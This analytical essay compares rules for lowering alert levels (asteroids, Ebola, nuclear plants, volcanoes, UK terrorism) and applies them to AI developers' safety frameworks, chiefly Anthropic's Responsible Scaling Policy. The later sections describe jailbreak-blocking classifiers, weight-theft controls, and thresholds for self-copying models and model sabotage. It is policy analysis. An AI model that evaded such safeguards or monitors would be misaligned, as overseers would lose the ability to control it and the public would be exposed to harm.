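The 3.1% peak was the highest chance of impact NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). Live Science's *Asteroid YR4 impact odds plummet as NASA changes threat level of 'city-killer'* reported that the asteroid had been at level 3 since January. The Weather Network's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 now poses no significant threat to Earth* (2025) describes its brief stop at level 1 on the way down.

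The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose before it fell, although the asteroid's path never changed. The European Space Agency explained in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* that a growing share of the possible orbits led to an impact. Suppose the places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact form a line 100 Earth diameters long, with the Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is then about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth diameters and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If the next observations leave the Earth off the line, the chance suddenly drops to almost zero.

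The scale needs no hold period because each observation refines the estimate of one fixed orbit. A low figure based on more data is unlikely to rise again, as a monthly count of plots might. Astronomers also had almost eight years to correct a mistake.

The International Asteroid Warning Network sends out a notification when an asteroid's chance of impact rises above 1% and another when it drops below 1% (IAWN, 2025). The final notification came on 24 February, four days after the chance had fallen to 0.27%. Astronomers had chosen the thresholds beforehand, so hardly any judgement was needed at the time. NASA and ESA could also check each other's calculations, and ESA's peak estimate of 2.8% was close to NASA's.

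The criterion covers only what the scale measures. On 24 February the asteroid still had a 1.7% chance of hitting the Moon, but the risk of a lunar impact doesn't affect the Torino level.

### Ebola outbreaks

A country can declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, as WHO (2014) explained when it declared the end of Nigeria's outbreak. The longest incubation period is 21 days, so anyone the last patient infected should have fallen ill in the first 21 days. The other 21 days are a safety margin.

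The rule must also set the day the count begins, which official texts have described in different ways. Thompson, Morgan and Jalava (2019), in *Rigorous surveillance is necessary for high confidence in end-of-outbreak declarations for Ebola*, give it as the day of the last possible exposure to a confirmed case. In WHO's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015), the count ran from the day the last patient tested negative for the second time. If the last patient dies, it runs from the day of a safe burial. During the West African epidemic, a WHO subcommittee was responsible for setting the end date.

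Starting the count at the last patient's recovery or death makes the wait longer if the patient survives. In West Africa, patients who died did so about 8 days after their symptoms began, on average, while survivors took about 15 days to recover. The declaration would therefore come around 50 days after the last patient's first symptoms if the patient died and 57 days if the patient lived, although the risk from people infected early in the illness is the same.

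Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, tested the rule on simulated outbreaks with features of the West African epidemic. They let some cases go unreported and checked how often new cases appeared after 42 days without a reported case. In most of their scenarios, the chance that the outbreak was over by then was below 46%. After a further 90 days it was above 95%, unless the disease had still been spreading unusually fast towards the end. They counted every later case, including those that would have gone unreported, so some of the declarations they classed as mistaken would have looked correct in real life.

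Other modellers are less worried. Thompson and colleagues calculated that health workers can be 95% confident an outbreak is over after 42 days if they detect 79% of cases. If they detect only 40%, they need to wait 62 days. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* found that a shorter wait might have been enough after an outbreak at Likati in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where health workers had traced contacts intensively. But just before the second case appeared, the same method gave a 96% chance that the outbreak was already over. That could have been bad luck, or the model's assumptions about how Ebola spreads could have been wrong for Likati.

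All of this work shows the same weakness in the 42-day rule, which treats a day with no reported cases as a day with no cases. A country that stops looking for Ebola can easily reach 42 days, so a criterion based on an absence of reports needs a minimum standard of surveillance as well as a hold period.

WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola in May 2015. By the time WHO published *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (2016), the virus had returned twice, and WHO warned that more flare-ups were likely. Some flare-ups in the region came 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after a declaration. The virus can survive for months in people who have recovered, and they can occasionally pass it on, for instance through sex. A rule based on the incubation period fits the way outbreaks usually end, but it does not account for transmission from survivors.

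The damage was smaller than it might have been because WHO stands down in stages. A country that completes the 42 days enters 90 days of heightened surveillance, and all four of those flare-ups fell within 90 days of a declaration. Djaafara and colleagues propose making the stages more explicit, with a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's symptoms began and an official one after 90 more days of surveillance. The preliminary declaration could still come too early. In their simulations, if each patient infected 0.6 others on average, reaching 95% confidence that the outbreak was over took about 72 days with perfect isolation of patients and 107 days with none.

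*Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* (Hart, Buckingham and colleagues, 2024) treats the decision as a balance between the benefits of relaxing measures and the risk of a resurgence. On that view, the standard does not have to be 95%, and a country with good clinics and a ruined economy could reasonably accept less certainty than one that would struggle to contain a resurgence.

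For some diseases, officials can declare an outbreak over while cases are still occurring. In a Nigerian meningitis outbreak, they required eight weeks with weekly cases below the epidemic and alert threshold. South Africa declared its listeriosis outbreak over after three months without a case of the outbreak strain, once the overall infection rate had also returned to its earlier level. These are better models for terrorism than the Ebola rule, since no large country can expect its terrorist threat to disappear.

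An international emergency ends when the WHO Director-General decides it does, not when the 42-day count is complete. One disease can therefore have a strict stand-down rule at one level and a discretionary review at another. WHO declared such an emergency on 17 May over Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with two confirmed cases exported to Uganda (WHO, 2026).

### Nuclear plants

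American nuclear plants have four emergency classes: Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. Plants base their own rules on guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body.

The rules for raising the class are precise. A plant declares an Alert if a release would give someone off the site a dose above 10 millirem, a Site Area Emergency above 100, and a General Emergency above 1,000. Staff have 15 minutes to assess and declare an emergency once their instruments show the plant has passed a threshold. If they expect the plant to pass one very soon, they should act as if it already had. If they detect a release and don't know when it began, they should assume it has already lasted long enough to meet the threshold.

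NEI (2012) sets a much looser condition for lowering the class. A plant may downgrade when the event or condition "no longer exists, and other site-specific downgrading requirements are met". The guidance sets no deadline for downgrading and no national hold period.

A nuclear plant at Alert can either downgrade the emergency or terminate it, as can one at Site Area Emergency if it has no long-term damage. After a General Emergency, or a Site Area Emergency with long-term damage, the plant terminates the emergency and enters recovery without passing through the lower classes. This is presumably because a wrecked reactor will never return gradually to normal operation, and calling its condition an "Alert" would suggest a minor fault.

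In the next edition, NEI (2024) deleted the table that set out these options because users had said it was not useful. The US nuclear regulator endorsed that edition the following September (NRC, 2025). An earlier NEI draft kept the general condition for downgrading and left the details to each plant's procedures. Leaving the details to plants may be sensible, since their managers know the equipment, but it makes the national rules far more detailed about raising the class than about lowering it.

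The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, has a fuller list of conditions for ending an emergency that affects the public:

- Operators have the source under control and expect no further significant releases.
- Experts have assessed the doses people received and what will happen when protective measures end.
- The authorities have carried out a new hazard assessment and have arrangements ready for another emergency.
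- They have consulted the people affected.
- Someone takes a formal decision and makes it public.

The IAEA acknowledges that most countries have paid less attention to ending an emergency than to responding to one. Its criteria for ending an emergency rely heavily on judgement, because people can disagree about whether they understand a situation well enough. The criteria can also cause delays, since new emergency plans can take a long time to agree. The IAEA therefore suggests an interim response capability, so that authorities don't have to prolong one emergency while they finish the plans for the next.

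Under the same guidance, an emergency can end in one district before another, and food restrictions can stay in place after it ends. The authorities can therefore let people return home before local milk is safe to drink.

### Volcanoes

Volcanologists have no common rule. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the World Organisation of Volcano Observatories (WOVO), explains that only the aviation colour codes follow an international standard. Volcanoes behave too differently for a single standard, and monitoring capabilities and local needs also vary.

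Most systems describe the lower level in words and leave the decision to scientists. The US Geological Survey defines "Advisory", the second of its four levels, differently for a volcano that is becoming restless and one that is calming down. Before the level is lowered to Advisory, activity must have decreased "significantly", a term the Survey does not define. Scientists then continue to watch for a renewed increase.

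Some volcanologists have added a hold period to their stand-down criteria. At Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, scientists worried about the lull that can come before a large eruption, so their alert table required them to wait a week after activity declined before going from level 4 to level 3, and 72 hours before going from level 3 to level 2.

In September 2017 Indonesian scientists raised the alert for Mount Agung in Bali to the highest of four levels, and more than 100,000 people left the area. The earthquakes then declined, and the scientists lowered the alert by one level on 29 October. The volcano began to erupt on 21 November, and they restored the highest level six days later. A one-week wait like Pinatubo's would have made no difference. A wait that lasted until the eruption would have kept people away for at least three more weeks, and nobody could have known in October that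 this was the right length.

Studies of past crises give more information about raising alert levels than about lowering them. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes to see how well the levels reflected unrest beforehand, and classed 75 of them (39%) as missed. This doesn't tell us whether observatories lower their levels too late. But if more than a third of eruptions came without an alert, a volcano that looks quiet is not reliably safe, so scientists have good reason to be cautious about lowering the level.

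### Two thresholds and a clock

Hysteresis, a gap between the threshold for raising the level and the threshold for lowering it, can make a rule less sensitive to short lulls. Suppose officials raise the level when the monthly chance of attack goes above 5%, and lower it only after the chance has stayed below 2% for 60 days. With a reading every 30 days, they need three low readings in a row to lower it. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

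| Day | Reading | Single threshold at 5% | Raise above 5%, lower below 2% | The same, with a 60-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | High | High | High |
| 30 | 4% | Low | High | High |
| 60 | 5.5% | High | High | High |
| 90 | 4.5% | Low | High | High |
| 120 | 5.2% | High | High | High |
| 150 | 3% | Low | High | High |
| 180 | 1.8% | Low | Low | High |
| 210 | 2.4% | Low | Low | High |
| 240 | 1.5% | Low | Low | High |
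| 270 | 1.2% | Low | Low | High |
| 300 | 1.0% | Low | Low | Low |

The level changes six times in five months with a single threshold, but only twice with the gap. The 60-day count begins on day 180, restarts after the 2.4% reading on day 210, and ends on day 300. The full rule therefore keeps the level up five months longer than the single threshold.

The full rule is clearly better in this series. With the costs used earlier, keeping the higher level for those five months costs £50 million and averts about £40 million in expected losses, a net cost of about £10 million. Under the single threshold, officials stand down and start again twice, at £30 million each time. The country also spends two months at the lower level when the measures would have been worth more than they cost, which loses another £14 million.

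In this example, the gap alone prevents the unnecessary changes of level. The hold period adds four months without preventing any, because the reading never goes back above 5% after day 150. If the reading had jumped to 5.5% on day 210, the hold would have kept officials from lowering the level and raising it again a month later. Designers therefore need a rough estimate of how often a lull is followed by a relapse.

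A gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering the level can also keep the level from changing when it should. If the reading settles at 2.2%, between the two thresholds, the level stays wherever it was indefinitely. At 2.2% the measures cost £10 million a month and avert £8.8 million in losses, so a high level wastes £1.2 million a month for as long as the reading stays there. The rule then produces a ratchet even though no official has done anything wrong. Requiring a review once the reading has spent, say, six months between the thresholds would deal with this.

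### The parts of a usable criterion

A written criterion needs an observable quantity, a threshold and a hold period, though the hold can be zero. It should also name who decides, state who has to prove what, lower protection in steps where possible, and set a rule for raising the level again.

| Part | Asteroids | Ebola | US nuclear plants | Volcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Calculated chance of impact | Reported cases | Plant conditions and doses | Earthquakes, gas, ground movement |
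| Threshold | Below 1 in 1,000 for level 0 (small objects) | No new cases | The condition has gone | Usually a description in words |
| Hold period | None | 42 days | Left to each plant | Occasionally; 72 hours or a week at Pinatubo |
| Who decides | The calculation settles it | Health authorities, under WHO's criteria | Emergency director, under site procedures | Usually the observatory's scientists |
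| Steps down | Can pass through level 1 | 90 days of extra surveillance | Only after less serious emergencies | Usually one level at a time |
| Going back up | Chance rises again | A new confirmed case | Any trigger met again | Renewed unrest |

The burden of proof matters most when information is missing. When a full Moon makes the sky too bright for astronomers to see a faint asteroid, its rating stays the same until they have new data. Nuclear staff who don't know when a release began have to assume the worse case. Under the Ebola count, missing reports favour lowering the alert level. Designers should choose one of these defaults deliberately, because every system will sometimes lack data.

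### What a terrorism level could borrow

The UK's terrorism threat system has some of these parts. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the level, and every change in the national level since 2006 has been by one step. The UK does not publish a quantity, threshold or hold period, and attackers might take advantage of them if it did.

A rule based on a published count of plots would be the easiest to exploit. If the level fell after six months with fewer than two late-stage plots, a group that took orders from one leader could wait out the six months. The rule would work better against the individuals and small groups behind much of Britain's current threat, because people who have never met can't agree to pause together. The agencies could also exploit the rule, because they decide which plots count as late-stage.

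JTAC could avoid much of this by basing the level on its own estimate of the chance of an attack in the next six months. It might raise the level to Severe when the estimate is above 75%, and lower it when the estimate has been below 60% at two reviews in a row. Attackers can't see the estimate, so knowing the thresholds would be of little use to them. With reviews every six months, the level could stay up for almost a year after the danger fell. Monthly reviews after the first low estimate would shorten this delay considerably.

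Outsiders couldn't verify the estimate either, because only people with access to secret intelligence can check JTAC's work. NASA and ESA, by contrast, each calculated the asteroid's odds from observations that other astronomers could use. A second team with access to the intelligence could make its own estimate before seeing JTAC's. Two teams reading the same reports might make the same mistakes, but a large disagreement would at least show that the level depended partly on judgement.

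Some conditions would have to stay secret, especially at Critical, where soldiers can return to barracks after a reduction. If attackers knew that the hold period was 60 days, they would know how long to wait. JTAC could choose a hold period at random between 60 and 120 days and give it to the Intelligence and Security Committee in a sealed note when the level goes up. For moves between Severe and Substantial, where protection hardly changes, I doubt secrecy is worth much.

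The note would also make it harder to invent the conditions afterwards. JTAC should be free to revise them, since WHO's experience in West Africa shows that a sensible rule can fail to account for how a danger persists. But each revision should have a date and a reason, so that the Committee can tell whether analysts changed the rule because they learned something or because the old conditions were about to require lowering the alert level.

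The burden of proof could vary with the tier. The American advisers' 15-day default put the burden on whoever wanted to keep an alert, which suits a short and expensive level like Critical. At Severe, JTAC could keep the level without fresh evidence until a date it had set in advance, after which it would have to justify each extension.

The rule for raising the level again is the easiest part of the criteria to publish. The Fishmongers' Hall attack came less than a month after JTAC lowered the level to Substantial, and JTAC left it there. It could have announced in advance that one attack by a lone individual would not automatically reverse a reduction. Attackers would learn nothing useful from such a rule, and officials could cite it after an attack.

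## What AI developers' safety frameworks say about relaxing safeguards

Some AI developers use tiers much like those of an alert system, but based on what an AI model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says the model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

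Anthropic calls its graded sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-2 was the baseline for every model. It included training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting them from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added stronger barriers to misuse and enough security to stop most criminals and terrorists from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. One threshold for ASL-3 was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the terms used for terrorism, passing a threshold is like a change in the threat level, and an ASL is like a response level.

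### Four ways down

A released model keeps its capabilities, whereas a terrorist group can lose its bomb-maker and an outbreak can end. The model can even become more dangerous as users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to new tools. As with terrorism, a year without incidents under strong safeguards is poor evidence that the safeguards are no longer needed.

A developer can still relax safeguards in four ways. It can find that its first measurement was wrong and that the model was below the threshold all along. It can replace a safeguard with another that works at least as well. It can argue that the outside world has changed, because defences have improved or because other models already offer the same dangerous help. Or it can rewrite its policy to require less protection for the same model. Withdrawing the model would also end the need to police its users, but someone would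 have to guard the weights as long as they existed.

The incentives also differ from those in counter-terrorism. An official who keeps a terrorism level high places most of the burden on other people, while an AI developer's safeguards use its own computing power, delay its launches and annoy its customers. Outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $1 million a month and would avert half of a $10 billion loss. Under the holding rule, the public should want to keep it while the monthly chance of that loss is above 0.02% (1 / 5,000). If the company would bear only $200 million of the loss, its own threshold is 1%, fifty times higher. Critics of AI companies therefore worry more that safeguards will be dropped too soon or never adopted than that they will outlast the danger.

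### The precaution of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed that level. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold, and it also wanted practice with the new safeguards before they became essential. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

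The main new barrier was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, prompting techniques that reliably get past a model's defences, because it thought an attacker would need long and repeated help rather than a single fact. It also put in place more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so that copying such a large file would take a thief a long time and might be noticed.

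Anthropic wrote in the announcement that if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold, "we may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections". The longer report also mentioned returning to ASL-2. This is a stand-down condition of the first kind, a corrected measurement, but it is loose. Anthropic gave no date for finishing the tests and did not say which result would settle the matter. Even a clear result would have permitted a reduction without requiring it.

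Anthropic appears never to have used the option to relax its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and had been working to improve them ever since. In later policies, it promises to maintain or strengthen them for models that pass the weapons threshold. That promise presumably would not cover a model found to be below the threshold, so the option may still formally exist.

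The burden of proof made safeguards difficult to relax. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was comfortably below it. It therefore had to raise safeguards when it could not rule out danger, and could lower them only once it had ruled danger out. By early 2026, Claude models passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, though passing them did not prove it was above. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

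Passing an easy test is only weak evidence that a model is over the threshold. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is over it. Every model over the threshold would pass the test, but so would 80% of those below it. A pass then raises the chance only to about 45%. A fail would have shown that the model was below the threshold, but capable models no longer fail.

The safeguards were also fairly inexpensive to keep. Anthropic reported that the classifiers added moderate computing costs and that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost to the company. Removing the protection from Opus 4 would have saved little, because Anthropic was about to release more capable models that would probably need the same protection. Two of the explanations for long alerts, uncertain evidence and the low cost of maintaining the level, fit this case equally well.

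Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. The review was meant to confirm that the safeguards were suitable and sound, so it would be more likely to catch a weak safeguard than an unnecessary one. The safeguards would not expire automatically without re-approval, and Anthropic replaced the whole policy before the first year was up.

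OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

### Exchanging one safeguard for another

Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 safeguards for some customers from the start. A laboratory developing vaccines, for example, may need to ask about things the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic therefore offered exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with, after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had complied with its usage rules. The exemptions cover only certain classifier actions, and Anthropic still monitors exempt accounts and can switch the classifiers back on if it finds misuse.

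Relaxing safeguards for vetted organisations is the reduction in Anthropic's documents that comes closest to a usable stand-down criterion. It states who qualifies, lowers protection in a small step and allows protection to be restored. Version 2.2 also required the company to demonstrate that vetting, monitoring and the other controls gave assurance equivalent to the safeguard it was switching off. The weakness is that protection then depends partly on the vetted organisation's own security. Someone who steals a researcher's password gets a model with fewer safeguards, which is presumably why Anthropic asks about security as well as good intentions.

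A developer can also exchange one safeguard for another for all users. Since October 2024, Anthropic has defined ASL-3 mainly by the result it should achieve instead of by a list of measures, which lets engineers make such exchanges. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, allows the specific measures to change but requires the classifiers to be at least as robust as the first ones.

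That promise means little unless someone measures robustness. To be 95% sure that fewer than one jailbreak attempt in a hundred would succeed, testers need about 300 attempts in a row without a success. That holds only if the attempts resemble those of real attackers, who will keep inventing new methods. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which helps, but if they find fewer, it could mean that the defences have improved or that the outsiders have lost interest.

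### When a rival has no safeguards

Changes in the outside world could justify relaxing safeguards in two ways. A model's advice on making a virus would do less harm if vaccines arrived faster and every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders. A developer's safeguards would achieve less if a rival released an equally capable model without any protection, because attackers could use that model instead. The frameworks discuss the second case at length and the first hardly at all. In version 2.2 of its policy, however, Anthropic thought that defenders' use of similar abilities might make stricter safeguards against cyber-attacks unnecessary.

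Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy based its weapons threshold on how much more an attacker could do with full access to the model than with online resources from 2023. Because that baseline was fixed, Claude would not fall back below the threshold if other companies released many dangerous models. But the policy judged safeguards by how much more harm an attacker could do with Claude than with "other available tools". That baseline shifts as other tools improve, so the required safeguards could weaken even if the threshold stayed the same.

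The policy also contained an explicit exception, in a footnote to the rules for changing it. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The original 2023 policy had a much narrower exception, which according to Williams and Freund applied in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

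OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included a similar clause with stricter conditions. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had produced a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

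The last condition prevents a race all the way to the bottom, but it lets the least careful company set the level for everyone else. Five developers that each promise only to stay a little above the worst could all drop to just above that company's level. The reasoning is also more convincing for one company than for many. Suppose a rival's model without safeguards adds one percentage point to this year's chance of a catastrophe, and removing the safeguards from a second model would add another tenth of a point. The second developer can fairly call its contribution small, but ten developers using the same argument would together add about a full point.

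Neither clause included a rule for restoring safeguards. If a rival later added safeguards or withdrew its model, the reason for the reduction would be gone. If the rival had published its weights, however, people would keep their copies and the change would be permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic could have covered both cases by promising to review any reduction once the rival's conduct changed.

Google DeepMind's safeguards depended on rivals in a more general way than OpenAI's. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and its tests have alert thresholds that are meant to go off before a model reaches one. The February 2025 version described some of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. Whether DeepMind followed its own protocols might therefore depend on whether others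 adopted similar ones. OpenAI would have had to identify a particular rival and announce an exception, whereas DeepMind could cite a general lack of agreement, possibly before putting a safeguard in place at all.

### Rewriting the policy

Anthropic had used the fourth way down several times before 2026, mostly for small changes. Under its 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this threshold a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it no longer believed that these abilities required ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had first considered.

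Some of Anthropic's changes followed failures to comply with its own policy. It had promised to test its models every three months, and finished one round three days late. Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. In the same October 2024 revision, it extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. In its running record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) justifies the longer interval as a way to avoid rushed testing. That may well be correct, but a developer that relaxes a rule after failing to meet it can always cite some lesson from the experience as a reason.

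The timing of version 2.2 raises the same suspicion, because even if the change was justified, Anthropic lowered a standard just before it had to meet it. The version took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. Its main change was that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using one jailbreak.

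Other developers have also changed which risks their frameworks cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in April 2025 and left it to other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, was Anthropic's largest rewrite of the policy. The company kept some of its old commitments as plans it would follow whatever its rivals did, and turned the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The table compares the policy before the rewrite with version 3.4, which keeps the new structure.

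| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an ASL is | A standard that a model must meet once it passes a capability threshold | A name for the safeguards on existing models |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required above the weapons threshold | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Security against attackers backed by states | Required before a model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry |
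| If safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent temporary measures, or else withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| If rivals lack safeguards | May lower its own requirements, with a public acknowledgement | May proceed partly on that ground, with an analysis and the approval of its board and an outside trust |

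ASL-4 therefore disappeared before Anthropic had fully defined it or any model had triggered it. The company now considers a list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. For the most advanced models, it recommends roughly the fourth of five security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation. That level is meant to withstand most attacks by states.

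Anthropic's old pledge to pause depended on whether its own safeguards were good enough, while its new commitments depend on its competitors. In one scenario, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the commitment ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. This is a written stand-down criterion that can be met when a competitor catches up, even if the danger is as great as before.

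In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for safety. Anthropic will then delay its own work until it matches or exceeds their overall efforts. The most likely situation is between these two scenarios, with several companies close together and at least one having weak safeguards. The policy does not require a delay in that case. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any individual safeguard that a rival has if it works better and costs no more, though it will not necessarily delay its work to do so.

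The four revisions since February have changed less. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Versions 3.2 and 3.4 changed the oversight of the company's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, gained the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. But the company used to have to show the complete report to nearly all staff. Now it has to show it to at least 200 employees, and nearly all staff get a version with a few passages removed.

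Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but it is unclear whether the new threshold is easier or harder to meet. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a team with moderate resources cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Since May, damage comparable to that of Covid-19 has been enough, which is easier to meet. But the model must now be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which seems harder than giving significant help. A model could therefore meet either version of the threshold without meeting the other.

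The thresholds for automated AI research have changed as well. Version 2.2 had two, and a model would reach the first if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the first threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule that out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Version 3.4's threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

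Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the day of that announcement, and its Risk Reports now cover the same subject. But this work, once a requirement that a model was about to trigger, is now a general practice that the company can adjust.

### What the European code adds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers choose their own thresholds but sets rules for how they change them. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed.

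A signatory must write a safety framework with measurable tiers of risk and decide in advance when each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting the model or taking it off the market. It also reviews the framework at least once a year. When it changes the framework, it must record what changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the full new text within five business days.

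Those rules make the fourth way down visible to a regulator, which a voluntary policy can't do, but they don't forbid it. A company could lower a threshold and send the AI Office a plausible written reason on time. The office would then have to judge whether the new framework still met the code, using evidence that comes largely from the company.

The code also makes any company's voluntary policy less important. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond its own policy in separate documents, so it could drop a promise from the policy while the law still required the same conduct. Someone who read only the policy would then overestimate how much Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards.

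### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. First, capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. When a model was near a threshold, the company added the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and rivals that the danger was real. Second, the hardest safeguards need collective action. RAND had called its highest security level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic and its supporters feared that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

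Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have violated the spirit of the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to stop.

Critics mainly object that Anthropic dropped the pledge just as it was about to become hard to keep, which is when a promise matters most. Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the change, because without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Keeping it by pausing would have been a sacrifice, and therefore a believable signal that the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to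 high risk while justifying the release will not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also reported that some people had lost trust in the company, and feared that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the pledge was never unconditional. The policy had included an exception for reckless rivals from the beginning, although many people had read the pledge as binding and the company had not corrected them. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They came to think an honest change was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also thought it was better than using the old exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

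That exception both supports and weakens Anthropic's case. It already covered the situation the company feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others race ahead, but only once a rival had passed a threshold without safeguards or was about to. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation had not yet arisen. The rewrite let the company drop the stricter default in advance, without showing that any particular rival had behaved badly.

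Anthropic published version 3.0 with a long explanation and keeps the old versions online. Some critics describe rewriting the rules as an unannounced way to relax safeguards, but that is unfair in this case. The better complaint is that nobody could have known beforehand what would justify the change. Under version 2.2, the board could rewrite the policy on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for it, after consulting the trust. Apart from the footnote about rivals, version 2.2 did not specify what evidence they would need.

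Ambiguity is the weaker of Anthropic's two reasons. The company had already dealt with ambiguous results by assuming the worst, and it found the cost reasonable. Ambiguity becomes a serious problem only when the safeguard is very expensive, as a pause would be. If a pause in the earlier example cost $50 million a month instead of $1 million, the public would still want it whenever the monthly chance of the $10 billion loss was above 1%, but the company would want it only above 50%. A self-interested developer would therefore keep the cheap safeguards and drop the expensive promise to pause, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

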